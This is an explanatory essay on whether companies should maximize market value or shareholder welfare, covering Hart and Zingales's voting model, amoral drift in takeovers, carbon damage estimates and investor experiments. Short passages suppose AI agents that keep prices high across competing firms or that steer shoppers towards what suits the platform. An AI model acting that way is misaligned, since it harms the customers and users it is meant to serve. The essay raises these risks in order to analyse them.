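Many shareholders own small pieces of hundreds of companies, often through a fund, so they can lose money when one of their companies harms another. If the river's fish belonged to a fishing company with the same owners as the factory, the dirty plan would bring those owners 150 from the factory and cost them 60 at the fishing company, leaving them with 90. They would prefer the clean plan even if they cared only about money.

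If the owners held only part of the fishing company, they would still prefer the clean plan as long as they held more than 5/6 of it. The threshold is the same as for s because each is the fraction of the damage that the owners bear. But a manager who maximizes the factory's own market value ignores the effect on the fishing company's shares.

Hart and Zingales think that telling managers to maximize the total value of their shareholders' investments would prevent some of the harm companies do to each other, but they warn that it would also weaken competition. Suppose a second ferry company served the island and could earn an extra $500 a month by cutting its fare, which would take $800 of profit from the first. Shareholders who owned both companies equally would lose $300 a month in total, so they would prefer the second company to keep its fare high. Passengers would then pay more, although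 the companies had never agreed to fix prices. Hart and Zingales fear that antitrust law would be powerless to stop this because it targets such agreements.

AI managers could follow this logic without anyone intending it if an owner of many companies told them all to maximize the portfolio's value. Hadfield and Koh raise the related possibility that a developer who sells AI agents to competing firms could profit from agents that are good at keeping prices high. A portfolio objective also wouldn't protect people whose losses don't appear in any company's accounts. If independent fishermen owned the boats, or the waste made children ill, the portfolio would lose little or no value.

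### The damage from companies' carbon emissions

Carbon dioxide does harm all over the world, much of it in the future, so the victims can hardly bargain with the companies that emit it. Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2025), in *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?*, estimated the damage as a share of profits. For each of about 15,000 public companies, they multiplied direct greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes by $190, the EPA's 2022 estimate of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and divided the result by operating profit. The average was 44%, close to the 40% for the factory's dirty plan.

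A few heavy polluters greatly raise the average carbon damage as a share of profits. The median was about 4%, according to Chicago Booth's *Corporate Carbon Emissions Equated to 44 Percent of Profits*. Utilities, materials, energy and transport produced 89% of the total damage, and Fortune (2023) reported that damage from utilities averaged more than twice their profits. Counting carbon damage would therefore hardly change how profitable most companies look, though at some companies the damage would exceed profits several times over.

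The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to a tonne of emissions. At $51, which the Obama administration used, the average would fall to about 12% of profits. At $250, which includes some harms that the $190 figure omits, it would be about 58%. The emissions figures are uncertain too. The full article, *Accurate reporting is critical for markets and climate policies* (2023), explains that only 31% of the companies had reported their emissions directly. A data firm estimated the rest, mostly from other companies' voluntary reports.

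Counting only direct emissions avoids counting the same tonne twice, but it can make similar companies look very different. A steelmaker that burns coal on site appears much dirtier than one that buys electricity from a coal plant. The economist Paul Romer gave Associated Press (2023) the example of his move from New York to Boston. Emissions from the moving company's truck count towards corporate damage, but emissions from Romer driving his books there don't. If the figures put the moving company out of business, Romer would have to drive everything himself, and total emissions would not change.

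A carbon tax would reduce profits by less than 44%, because companies would pass some of the tax on to customers and workers. Share prices also leave out less than the full 44%, because some companies already pay for permits to emit and others bear the cost of regulations. Still, according to the article, companies generally pay much less per tonne than the damage their emissions cause. In terms of the factory example, s is above zero but well below 1.

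The figures also vary widely among companies in the same industry. If every company above its industry's median for damage relative to profit came down to that median, total emissions would fall by more than 70%. This suggests that many companies could pollute less and stay in business, though it doesn't show how much that would cost, and companies in the same industry may make quite different products.

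### What prices can tell an AI manager

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people use knowledge that no single person has. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without needing to know about the mine. A manager can therefore make good decisions about tin by looking at its price.

This doesn't work for the river, because nobody charges the factory for using it. The factory can sell its goods more cheaply than a cleaner competitor, so customers buy from it, and the profits raise its share price. An AI manager that looked only at prices would conclude the dirty plan was better. To find out otherwise, it would have to measure the water or ask the fishermen.

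AI agents that shop for people could also distort prices that now work well. Hadfield and Koh say this can be avoided if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are unbiased and independent. Those conditions may not hold if many agents share a model. Suppose 1,000 households each want 10 kilograms of fish a month. If half of their agents order 9 and the other half order 11, total demand is still 10,000 kilograms and the price doesn't change. If all the agents share a model and order 11, demand rises to 11,000 kilograms and the price goes up, even though nobody wants more fish.

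The Stockholm café's order of unwanted tomatoes was too small to affect anyone else. If copies of Mona ran ten thousand cafés and all made the same mistake, canneries might expand to meet demand for tomatoes that nobody wanted to eat. The canneries' share prices would rise, at least until the cafés ran out of money or shelf space. Someone could also cause such mistakes on purpose. Shahidi and colleagues expect sellers to design product information to influence AI shoppers, and warn that agents supplied by a shopping platform may steer people towards whatever suits the platform.

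But AI shoppers could also make prices more informative. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to be harder to fool with advertising and confusing contracts, which would give companies more reason to make what people want. Hadfield and Koh also cite a 2024 model by Dai and Koh in which agents' imperfect choices push prices down far enough to leave consumers better off overall.

Agents might also make customers a stronger check on pollution. Few people have time to investigate the factory behind every purchase, but an agent could do it in seconds if its owner asked. A company that polluted would then lose more sales, and s would rise. But the agents would need reliable information about the damage. They would have found nothing about PFOA in 1984, and they would still have to rely on estimates for most companies' carbon emissions.

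## Hart and Zingales's argument for shareholder welfare

A manager can't learn from the share price alone whether the owners would give up money to avoid harming a river. In their 2017 paper, Hart and Zingales worked out what owners would choose if asked, and why a company with freely traded shares may do the opposite.

Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that managers work for the owners, but they point out that owners are ordinary people who care about more than money. Some pay extra for an electric car or a free-range chicken. If someone would spend $100 to reduce pollution by $120, they ask, why wouldn't that person want a company they own shares in to do the same?

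### How an owner votes

In the model, a founder owns a whole company and is about to sell all of it to the public. A new board will then choose a clean plan or a dirty one. The dirty plan harms people who own no shares and may live in another country. As in the river example, Hart and Zingales use a profit of 100 for the clean plan, and a profit of 150 and damage of 60 for the dirty one.

Each shareholder has a social weight, λ, between 0 and 1, which is the share of the outside damage they count when they feel responsible for a decision. Someone with λ = 0 cares only about money, and someone with λ = 1 minds a stranger's loss as much as their own.

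A shareholder who owns a fraction α of the company receives 100α under the clean plan and 150α under the dirty one. Their portion of the social surplus is 100α under the clean plan and 90α under the dirty one. Hart and Zingales assume that a person who feels responsible takes a weighted average of the money and the social surplus, with weight λ on the surplus. They call this average the decision payoff.

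- Clean plan: (1 − λ)100α + λ100α = 100α
- Dirty plan: (1 − λ)150α + λ(150 − 60)α = α(150 − 60λ)

The shareholder votes for the clean plan if 100α is greater than α(150 − 60λ), which simplifies to λ > 50/60, or 5/6. If π stands for profit and d for damage, the general rule is λ > (π_dirty − π_clean)/d. Someone with 1% of the shares and λ = 0.5 values the dirty plan at 1.2 and the clean plan at 1, so they vote for the dirty plan. With λ = 0.9, they value the dirty plan at 0.96 and vote for the clean plan.

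The threshold is much lower when preventing pollution costs little compared with the damage it would cause. DuPont's incinerator would have cost about 5% of the damage it could prevent, so owners with a social weight above roughly 0.05 would have voted to build it.

Since λ can't exceed 1, owners never vote for a plan that is both less profitable and worse for society as a whole. If the waste did only 40 of damage, the threshold would be 1.25 and everyone would vote for the dirty plan. If the company gave 50 to charity and outsiders gained exactly 50, the threshold would be 1, the borderline case, and nobody would vote for the gift. Hart and Zingales can therefore treat Friedman's advice about corporate donations as a special case of their model.

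The voting rule doesn't depend on α, the size of the shareholding, because Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for damage in proportion to the shares they own. Without that assumption, someone with $1,000 in the company would weigh a few hundred dollars against the ruin of a whole river, and would nearly always vote to protect the river. They also assume that people vote as if their own vote will decide the result, since a vote that doesn't decide it makes no difference.

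Five years later, Hart and Zingales, in *The New Corporate Governance*, dropped the assumption of proportional responsibility and applied λ to a decision's whole effect on everyone else, including the other shareholders. In the river example, going clean costs an owner 50α, costs the other owners 50(1 − α) and brings outsiders 60, so the owner votes clean if λ > 50α/(10 + 50α). For a sole owner the threshold is still 5/6. For someone with 10% of the shares it is 1/3, and for someone with 1% it is about 0.05. As the shareholding approaches zero, an owner with any concern for others votes for whatever is best for society.

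Under the 2017 rule, a typical small investor must care almost as much about strangers as about themselves to vote for the clean plan, while under the later rule they hardly need to care about strangers at all. If the later rule is right, small shareholders should be more willing than large ones with the same values to vote for costly good behavior, whereas under the 2017 rule the size of the shareholding should make no difference.

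### Why people who would vote clean still buy dirty shares

Hart and Zingales distinguish the decision payoff from the final payoff, which is what a person ends up with. In the 2017 model, the final payoff is only money, 100α or 150α. People count the damage when choosing, but afterward they neither suffer from it nor enjoy having prevented it.

Hart and Zingales use litter as an example. Someone who drops a wrapper by accident may pick it up because they feel responsible for it, but will walk past one that somebody else dropped. Similarly, investors in the model pay full price for a polluter's shares if they had no part in its decision. The factory's shares are therefore worth 150 in total under the dirty plan and 100 under the clean one, even if every owner would vote for the clean plan. A founder who commits the company to the clean plan before selling it gives up 50, and will do so only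 if their own λ is above 5/6.

Hart and Zingales cite experiments in which people avoided being put in a position to give. In one, half of the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share money. In another, 10% to 25% of households didn't answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might come. These results support the idea that being asked changes how people behave. They don't show that people are indifferent to harm they had no part in, and some investors do refuse to hold polluters' shares.

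The distinction also raises the question of which payoff measures the owners' welfare. If the final payoff does, every owner in the 2017 model is better off with the dirty plan, and maximizing their welfare is the same as maximizing market value. The argument for shareholder welfare works only if what owners would choose when they feel responsible counts as what they want. That view is reasonable and matches how people usually think about conscience, but it is a moral premise that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

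### How a bidder can turn a clean company dirty

Suppose investors expect the board to choose the clean plan, so the company is worth 100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy the shares at a price that values the company at 120. The offer is unconditional, so the bidder will buy however many shares people sell. The bidder also announces that, after getting more than half of the shares, it will force the remaining owners to sell at a price that values the company at 110 (lawyers call this a freeze-out).

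The table shows the company value on which an owner's payment or remaining shares would be based.

| | Bid succeeds | Bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Owner sells to the bidder | 120 | 120 |
| Owner keeps the shares | 110 | 100 |

Selling is better whether the bid succeeds or fails. If it fails, an owner who sold can buy the shares back at the old price and keep the difference.

Even owners who care about the damage will sell, because no small owner's decision is likely to change the outcome. Suppose an owner has λ = 1 but thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that their shares will decide it. They count a thousandth of their portion of the damage, or 0.06α. Selling brings them at least 10α more than keeping the shares, so they sell, and so does everyone else. The bidder pays 120, switches to the dirty plan and earns 150, for a gain of 30. The old owners gain 20 and the fishermen lose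 60. This can happen even if every owner would have voted against the dirty plan.

Hart and Zingales call this pressure amoral drift. It can affect companies that never receive a bid, because a board that wants to keep its company clean knows that a bidder could profit by buying the company and abandoning that policy. They apply the same reasoning to workers. A bidder may profit by breaking unwritten promises that earlier managers made to employees, and owners who wanted the company to keep those promises may still sell.

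The result depends partly on the form of the bid. If the bidder will buy only after owners have offered more than half of the shares, the bid can also fail. If owners expect it to fail, they have no reason to offer their shares, and so it fails.

Nothing comparable pushes dirty companies to become clean. A prosocial buyer would have to pay 150 for the dirty factory, because its owners would refuse less. The buyer would then feel responsible for the river, choose the clean plan and earn 100, so they would lose 50 and do better not to bid. This is true even of someone who would have voted for the clean plan as a shareholder, since they don't feel responsible for the factory until they own it. Anyone who does care about the river would also prefer that someone else bear the loss.

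### What has weakened the drift

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that bidders in the United States can no longer easily do this. Court decisions have made it hard to freeze out the remaining owners at a price well below the original offer. In 2013 Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, created a faster way to complete a takeover. The State of Delaware's *New Delaware Law Allows Mergers to Close Quickly* (2013) explains that a bidder can use it only if it offers to buy all the shares and pays the remaining owners the same price as those who sold. The law firm Morris Nichols says lawmakers required equal prices to exclude coercive bids with a lower second price.

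If everyone gets 120, an owner who expects the bid to succeed loses nothing by refusing to sell. Owners still face some pressure to sell, because an owner who expects an unconditional bid to fail can sell at 120 and buy back at 100.

A more important obstacle is the poison pill. It typically lets the other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a bidder's stake passes a set limit, which makes the takeover far too expensive unless the board cancels the pill. Lipton, in *Pills, Polls, and Professors Redux*, recalls inventing it in 1982 and explains that if the board refuses to cancel it, the bidder's only option is to persuade shareholders to replace the board. That takes a vote, and shareholders who would have sold to the bidder may well vote against the dirty plan.

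Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for changes, also depend on other shareholders' votes. They can't exploit each owner's isolation as a bidder can, but they vote their own shares. If an activist bought 10% of the factory, supporters of the clean plan would need about 56% of the remaining shares to win.

The activist may also get help from fund managers who believe they have a legal duty to vote for the most profitable option. Hart and Zingales quote Larry Fink, the head of the fund company BlackRock, saying in 2016, "We only have one responsibility as investors: to maximize return." Hart and Zingales think fund managers are mistaken about this duty, but as long as managers believe in it, votes can produce the same drift as takeovers.

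Hart and Zingales also cite research by Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, who found that privately held companies curb pollution more than publicly traded ones. The finding fits the model's prediction that public companies will give less weight to the harm they do. But hostile bids were already rare when Hart and Zingales wrote, so the difference may exist more because a private company's few owners can give direct orders than because public companies fear a takeover.

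A founder who wants a dirty company can make takeovers easy. A founder who wants it to stay clean can keep shares with extra votes, leave a large stake to a foundation, as the founder of the brewer Carlsberg did, or write a mission into the charter, as benefit corporations do. Hart and Zingales prefer to let shareholders vote on the company's broad policy. The clean plan wins if the median shareholder's λ is above 5/6 and loses otherwise, so voting has no built-in bias towards either plan.

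### When competitors are dirty

Hart and Zingales found that competition can make owners more willing to vote for their company to stay clean. People often argue that competition drives out good behavior, because a company that pays to stay clean will lose to one that doesn't.

Suppose the factory can make up to 50 units. Each costs 5 to make with the dirty technology and 6 with the clean one. At a market price of 8, the dirty plan earns 3 per unit, or 150 in total, and the clean plan earns 2 per unit, or 100 in total. If competitors drive the price down, the results change as follows.

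| Market price | Dirty profit | Clean profit | λ needed to vote clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 100 | 50 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 5.5 | 25 | 0 | 0.42 |

At prices between 6 and 8, a lower price reduces both profits equally, so the clean plan costs the owners 50. Below 6, clean production would lose money, so the clean choice is to close. At 5.5, the owners give up only 25 by closing, because competition has already reduced their profit, and they still prevent 60 of damage.

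At that price, voting for the clean plan means voting to shut the factory, and Hart and Zingales warn that workers and managers may care a great deal about keeping it open. Shareholders might vote for the dirty technology if that were the only way to keep the factory running. They may also become less generous as they get poorer. The model assumes that the factory does the same damage however much it produces, and it ignores how the closure would affect the rest of the economy. The result is a reason to doubt a simple slogan about competition, but it doesn't show that competition generally makes companies kinder.

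The problem is harder when a single dirty rival would take over the factory's customers. Hart and Zingales raise this case but don't solve it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose customers want 50 units, and a rival can make them all for 5.5 each while doing 80 of damage. If the factory stays clean, it can't sell below 6, so the rival undercuts it and takes the market. If the factory goes dirty, it can charge just under 5.5, earn about 25 and do 60 of damage.

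An owner who counts only the damage they are responsible for will vote clean if their λ is above 0.42, and the damage to the river will be 80 instead of 60. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad that others would do anyway. In this example, refusing leaves both the fishermen and the owners worse off.

### Owners with a different conscience

Hart and Zingales conclude that bidders turn clean companies dirty but don't turn dirty companies clean. This result depends on people feeling responsible for what they do but not for what they fail to prevent. Hart and Zingales defend this assumption by citing Thomas Aquinas, who considered a wrongful act a graver sin than an omission. They add that someone who felt responsible for omissions would have to feel guilty about every company they had never invested in.

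Hart and Zingales also tried the model with consequentialist owners, who judge an action only by its results and so make no distinction between causing damage and allowing it. These owners vote by the same rule and still sell to the bidder, because one sale almost never changes the outcome. But a consequentialist who already owns part of a dirty company feels guilty about leaving it dirty. They will buy the rest and clean it up if the lost profit of 50 is less than αλ60, where α is the share they already own. Even with λ = 1, they would need to own more than 5/6 of the company already, and someone who owned 10% would bid only if the damage were above 500.

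This limit comes from assuming that guilt is proportional to shareholding. A consequentialist who counted the whole harm of 60 would pay 50 to prevent it, even without owning any shares. Hart and Zingales mention a 2007 model by David Baron in which people enjoy doing good and prosocial bidders buy dirty companies to clean them up. Such takeovers are hard to find, which suggests that few rich people feel this way, or that they have found cheaper ways to do good.

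Owners who follow Immanuel Kant's rule, to act only as they could want everyone to act, wouldn't excuse themselves because one sale makes no difference. Such an owner would sell to the bidder only if the gain of 20 outweighed 60λ, so anyone with λ above 1/3 would refuse. If all owners had λ = 1, no bid that harmed society could succeed, because the bidder can't offer a gain of more than 50 and the damage is 60. Hart and Zingales observe that people like this would also never shirk at work or sell a bad car at a good car's price. Most real shareholders probably fall well short of that, but a minority who refused to sell would make takeovers harder.

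### Whether owners' wishes are enough

Hart and Zingales suggest that directors could ask shareholders whether they would accept a lower return to avoid selling tobacco to children. Mejia (2021) finds the example troubling because it leaves the decision to shareholders. Shareholders would be wrong to sell cigarettes to children themselves, so they can't authorize a manager to do it for them. In Mejia's view, managers should serve only those shareholder wishes that are ethically permissible. Mejia and Bonaldi (2025), in *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, develop this criticism into principles that any shareholder-centred rule would have to meet.

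Mejia thinks obeying the law wouldn't be enough. Suppose the main shareholders of a social media company want its algorithms to keep people online longer, and false, enraging posts do this best. The law may allow the algorithms to promote such posts, partly because a law that punished every harmful lie would also suppress free speech. Mejia thinks profiting from such algorithms would still be wrong.

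Mejia (2019), in *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, argues that only some of an owner's moral duties pass to the manager. Managers inherit the duties that bind on every occasion, such as not enslaving anyone. Other duties, such as helping the needy, leave people some choice about when and how to fulfil them, and owners should generally do their own giving. Mejia therefore agrees with Friedman about charity but would forbid much that a strict profit rule would allow.

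The objection is serious because the voting model doesn't protect people without shares. If most of the factory's owners have λ = 0, they will vote to ruin the river, and under the model that is the right decision for the company. Mejia would first ask whether the owners have any right to ruin it.

Somebody then has to decide which wishes are permissible. Mejia gives this task to the board, advised by committees that include outsiders and have real power, and would leave contested questions such as abortion to the shareholders. But in slides from 2019, Zingales says managers lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to make social trade-offs. Mejia's amendment works best for a few things that almost everyone condemns. It gives less guidance about the river, where people may disagree over whether 60 of damage is a wrong that no profit can justify or a harm to weigh against the profit of 50.

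### Whether a broader objective costs too much

The economist Eugene Fama defends market value because the rule is cheap to write down and enforce. Workers and lenders usually negotiate fixed payments and shareholders take whatever is left, so shareholders bear most of the risk and get most of the control. Shareholders can all measure money on one scale, but welfare has many dimensions, and even owners who care about the same things will disagree about how much profit to give up for each.

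Fama (2021), in *Contract costs, stakeholder capitalism, and ESG*, gives the example of a company that promises half its profits to environmental and social causes. Some owners will think half is too much and others too little, and they will disagree about which causes to support. A vote leaves some owners on the losing side, and people who fear unpleasant surprises may not invest at all. Fama adds that people judge their welfare across everything they own and consume, which a company can't observe. For example, an owner who already pays for river conservation might not want the company's factory to do more to protect rivers.

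The donation example doesn't weaken Hart and Zingales's main argument, since they also think owners should usually do their own giving. Fama himself describes how people who dislike pollution may still buy a polluting company's cheaper product because one purchase makes so little difference. Owners sell to the amoral bidder for the same reason. A decision by the company as a whole avoids this problem, since every owner then bears part of the cost. Fama's point about what companies can't observe is stronger, though asking the owners would answer at least part of it.

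Another worry is that managers will use ethics as cover. An article in ProMarket points out that courts can check market value fairly easily. For instance, when a board has competing takeover bids, Delaware law requires it to accept the highest price. But a manager allowed to pursue shareholder welfare could spend the company's money on a friend's cause and call it a service to shareholders. In *Taking Shareholders’ Social Preferences Seriously*, Libson (2019) sees a new conflict between managers and owners over social aims. Libson suggests having shareholders submit their own proposals or having an independent board committee find aims for them to approve.

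Hart and Zingales accept that this is a legitimate worry, and a vote would limit what managers can do on their own. But the ProMarket article warns that labor unions and other organized groups may dominate the voting because they care more about the result than ordinary investors do. It also argues that if 51% of shareholders vote to spend money on a cause that the other 49% oppose, the vote in effect transfers wealth from the minority to the majority.

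That description doesn't fit the river example. If owners of 51% of the shares impose the clean plan, they lose 25.5 and the minority loses 24.5. The majority bears its full portion of the loss, and the fishermen get the benefit. Hart and Zingales also reply that no outcome is neutral. If forcing the clean plan on reluctant owners is a tax, so is forcing the dirty plan on owners who object to it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because owners forced into the clean plan lose money, while owners forced into the dirty plan receive money they would rather not have earned this way.

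Disagreement is harder to handle when owners differ about what counts as harm. Owners can all agree that dead fish are bad and vote according to how much they mind. But if a company sells abortion pills, some owners will see wider access as a great benefit and others as a grave wrong. Hart and Zingales admit that a vote may then fail to produce the best result for the owners as a group.

*Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* goes further and argues that shareholders' social preferences are conflicted and muted, and often favor less protection for stakeholders than the law already provides. If people who mind pollution sell their shares in polluters, the worst polluters will have the owners who care least about pollution. Hart and Zingales avoid this problem by assuming that prosocial people will hold shares in polluters at full price, so their case for voting is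 weaker wherever that assumption fails.

In their 2017 paper, Hart and Zingales concede that market value could be the best practical objective if shareholders' values differ widely enough, but they want evidence before accepting this. Asking for evidence seems right for cases like the river or DuPont's incinerator, where a modest cost would prevent a large and undisputed harm. The concession may apply to many deeply contested causes.

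### If AI agents bid, managed or voted

Hart and Zingales modelled people, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference from their assumptions. An AI bidder instructed to make money would act as if its λ were 0, whatever its owner's conscience. AI agents might also make bids cheaper. If preparing the factory takeover cost 35 in staff and fees, a gain of 30 wouldn't justify the bid, but it would if AI agents did the work for 5, unless a poison pill or a vote blocked the takeover.

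AI agents might also make prosocial takeovers more likely. In the model, a human doesn't buy the factory to protect the river because they don't feel responsible for the river until they own the factory. A charity could tell an AI agent to spend up to 50 whenever that would prevent 60 of damage. The agent wouldn't need to feel responsible, but the charity would still need donors, and each donor would prefer that others paid.

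Owners might escape the pressure to sell if AI agents handled their shares. Suppose copies of one agent advised the holders of 60% of the company. The agent's policy would decide whether the bid succeeded, so it would have to treat its choice as decisive. If the owners had told it to take the damage into account, it could reject the bid for all of them and keep the company clean. If they had told it to get the most money, it would probably hold out for a price closer to 150 and then sell.

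With an AI manager, a company could drift without a takeover. A bidder who wants to replace a scrupulous human team has to win control first, but whoever can edit an AI manager's instructions may be able to change the plan with one sentence. The change could also happen gradually, if someone revised the instructions each time the AI earned less than a competitor. If competition led to a price of 5.5, an AI manager told to keep the factory open would have to use the dirty technology, so the owners would need to say in advance whether they would rather close it.

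Mejia's objection would apply to AI managers too. A manager who serves only permissible wishes must sometimes refuse the owners, and an AI manager would do this reliably only if its developer had trained it to. The developer would then make some of the judgments that Mejia assigns to the board.

AI agents voting on shareholders' behalf could read every proposal, which few people have time to do. But in the 2017 model, an owner's concern for others affects a vote only because the owner feels responsible for it. Someone who hands all their votes to an agent may never face the question, like the households that didn't answer the door. If the agent voted for profit unless told otherwise, the factory's dirty plan could win even though most owners would have chosen the clean one if asked.

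## What shareholders want and what they will pay for it

If owners cared only about money, shareholder welfare and market value would be the same goal. The argument for shareholder welfare therefore depends on how much profit owners will give up to spare other people harm. Economists have tested this on investors and pension fund members, often with real money at stake. Most people in these studies would give up something, but it is much less clear how much they would give up or what they think they are paying for.

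### Three reasons to prefer the clean plan

One owner of the factory may not want to take part in polluting the river, another may want the river to be clean, and a third may want to look good to others. All three might vote for the clean plan, but they would want different things from a manager.

Suppose another company offers 130 for the factory and intends to keep polluting. An owner who only wants to avoid taking part in the harm can accept, because the sale brings in 30 more than the clean plan and ends their involvement, though the river stays as dirty as before. An owner who cares about the river still counts the damage after a sale, so they will keep the factory and run it cleanly if their λ (the share of the damage they count) is above 5/6. The owner who wants to look good will choose whatever other people admire, and may choose the dirty plan if nobody will find out.

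These owners have different kinds of λ. The first counts the damage only while holding the shares, the second would count it even if another company did the polluting, and the third counts it only while someone is watching.

### What investors pay for a company's good and bad effects

Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, tried to separate investors' wish to avoid profiting from harm from their wish to improve the world. In online experiments, 832 people who had passed a quiz on the rules bid real money for shares in invented companies. Every company paid a dividend. Some also gave money to a charity, some took money from it, and the rest did neither. Company profits were at most $1 in the main experiment.

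In one version, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share. A participant who cared only about the charity had no reason to change the bid, but bids rose by 37 cents for each extra dollar that went to charity. Participants were not fully attentive, since their bids rose by only 61 cents for each extra dollar of their own dividend. Bonnefon and colleagues corrected for this by dividing 0.37 by 0.61 and concluded that participants valued a dollar for the charity at about 61 cents.

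In another version, the charity's money changed only if the participant bought the share. Bids then rose by 55 cents per dollar instead of 37 cents, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that their participants wanted to own good companies and cared little about whether their purchase made a difference. That may be slightly too strong, because the difference in bids was close to significant and college graduates did respond more when their bids mattered. Raising the stakes fivefold didn't change the overall result, though the sums were still only a few dollars.

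If we read these figures as estimates of λ, an owner with a λ of 0.61 would value the dirty plan at 150 − 0.61 × 60, or about 113, and prefer it to the clean plan's 100. When bids decided what the charity received, the same correction gives 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85. That is just above 5/6, the λ at which the two plans are equally good, so the owner would choose the clean plan. The experiment is too imprecise to predict a vote on the river, but both figures are far above the 0.05 that would have justified DuPont's incinerator.

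The results also conflict with Hart and Zingales's assumption that investors will pay full price for a polluter's shares. Even participants who had no influence on the charity paid less for companies that took money from it. If most investors behaved this way, share prices would reflect more of their moral concerns than Hart and Zingales think, though buyers who don't mind the harm would still weaken the effect.

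Participants didn't treat a company's giving and their own as alternatives. Of the 718 who could donate to the charity at the end, 174 did, and how much the companies had given or taken made no detectable difference to their donations. When participants paid extra for a generous company's shares, the extra money went to the researchers, so someone who only wanted to help the charity would have bid less and donated the savings.

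### Whether people pay more to prevent more harm

In the Hart–Zingales model, an owner who would give up 5 to prevent 10 of damage would give up 50 to prevent 100. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) tested whether members of a Dutch investors' association show this proportionality. Each investor chose repeatedly between an ordinary fund and one that also reduced carbon dioxide emissions, with fees varied to measure how much extra the investor would pay for the green fund. The researchers then invested €1,000 for each of ten randomly chosen participants, according to their choices.

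About half of the 196 investors in the main analysis saw a green fund that saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the rest saw one that saved five tonnes. The first group would pay an average of €42.49 extra, and the second group €48.78. The difference was not statistically significant, although the second fund saved ten times as much carbon dioxide. Among 118 dedicated impact investors, many of them millionaires, the averages were €48.38 and €49.64.

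The investors had understood the information, and 95% could recall exactly how much carbon dioxide their fund saved. They could also respond to numbers. When the researchers instead varied a fund's past financial advantage tenfold, the extra fee investors would pay rose from €12.82 to €121.22.

No single λ fits these answers. On average, the investors thought saving a tonne of carbon dioxide cost about €99. If a tonne does roughly €100 of damage, the half-tonne fund prevents €50 of damage, and paying €42.49 for it implies a λ of about 0.85. The five-tonne fund prevents €500 of damage, so paying €48.78 implies a λ of about 0.10. Investors like these would seem to care enough to protect the river if we used the first estimate, but not nearly enough if we used the second.

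They may instead have had a rough budget for doing the right thing. They would pay about €45 on a €1,000 investment, or 4.5%. The clean plan would reduce the factory's value from 150 to 100, costing the owner of €1,000 of its shares about €333. People with a 4.5% budget would refuse that plan, but they would have accepted DuPont's incinerator, because its $19 million cost was well under 1% of the company's value.

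The choice of funds also affected the answers. Investors in another group, who saw both green funds side by side, would pay €31.09 for the half-tonne fund and €40.07 for the five-tonne fund. When the researchers divided both tonnages by ten, investors would still pay €28.01 and €36.89. They seem to have rewarded the better of the two funds with little regard for how good it was.

In Bonnefon and colleagues' auctions, by contrast, bids rose roughly in proportion to the amount the charity received. Heeb and colleagues suggest this is because participants could compare dollars for charity directly with dollars for themselves, while tonnes of carbon dioxide are harder to value. If so, a manager who asks owners about the river should state the damage in money. Someone would first have to put a price on the fish, and the owners' answer would depend on that price.

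Many investors also misjudge what their money achieves. *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2025) found that the median retail investor expects a €10,000 green investment to offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert said 2%, and the most common expert answer was zero. Learning this would disappoint an investor who wants to reduce harm, but might not bother one who only wants to avoid taking part in it.

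### Votes that affected people's pensions

A Dutch pension fund for retail workers, Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, has twice let its members decide part of its investment policy. Members can't move their savings elsewhere, and poor returns can reduce their pensions.

*Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, by Bauer, Ruof and Smeets, describes the first vote, in 2018. The fund was already pressing companies to support three of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. It asked members whether to add a fourth, on responsible consumption and production, and the board promised to follow the majority. Of the 1,669 who took part, 67.9% voted to add the goal, 10.8% voted against, and the rest had no opinion. The fund then increased the number of companies it talked to from 394 to 568.

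The vote showed real support for more pressure on companies, but it is weaker evidence that members would give up money for it. Only 14.8% of those who answered a question about returns expected the extra goal to lower them, and 42.5% didn't know. Among those who expected lower returns, 58% still voted for the goal. The 58% is the most useful figure for estimating λ, but it comes from about 200 people who weren't told how much they would lose.

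In the second vote, in 2025, the fund warned members that impact investing could reduce their pensions, according to *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Impact investing here meant lending to projects with a stated social or environmental aim. Members could choose to stop it, keep it at 1% of the portfolio or raise it to between 2% and 5%. The paper reports that 47.9% of the 13,619 voters wanted more and 15.6% wanted to stop. Its published shares add up to 102%, so these figures are approximate, and the fund's own summary, Pensioenfonds Detailhandel's *Jaarverslag In t Kort*, puts support for an increase at 41%. By either count, an increase was the most popular choice but fell short of a majority.

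The board agreed to raise impact investments from €300 million to €1.2 billion, an increase of less than €900 for each of the fund's more than one million members. If, for illustration, impact investments earned two percentage points a year less than other investments, each member would lose less than €18 a year. IPE, a pensions magazine, reports that the fund described 1% of the portfolio as equivalent to $3 per saver per month. The vote is good evidence that many people will risk a small sum for a social purpose, but we can't infer from it whether they would give up a third of a company's value to save a river.

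Before the vote, a small assembly of members had spent three days discussing sustainable investing. The discussion changed their reasons for sacrificing returns, but not how much they would sacrifice. The share who judged investments by fixed principles fell from 34.9% to 9.3%, and the share who judged them by their results rose from 20.9% to 44.2%. The researchers think that people often use simple rules when they can't work out what an investment does. The percentages are rough because there were only a few dozen participants, but they suggest that some people who seem to care only about not taking part in harm, as most of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants did, would care more about results if they had time to learn about them.

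### How far the answers depend on who is asked and how

Survey answers can be especially hard to translate into λ. *Private Sanctions*, by Hart, Thesmar and Zingales, surveyed a representative sample of Americans after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and 61% said companies should leave Russia regardless of the consequences. Taken literally, that answer requires an infinite λ, because no cost would be too high. It is better understood as a principle about whom companies should do business with, which respondents could state without giving up any money.

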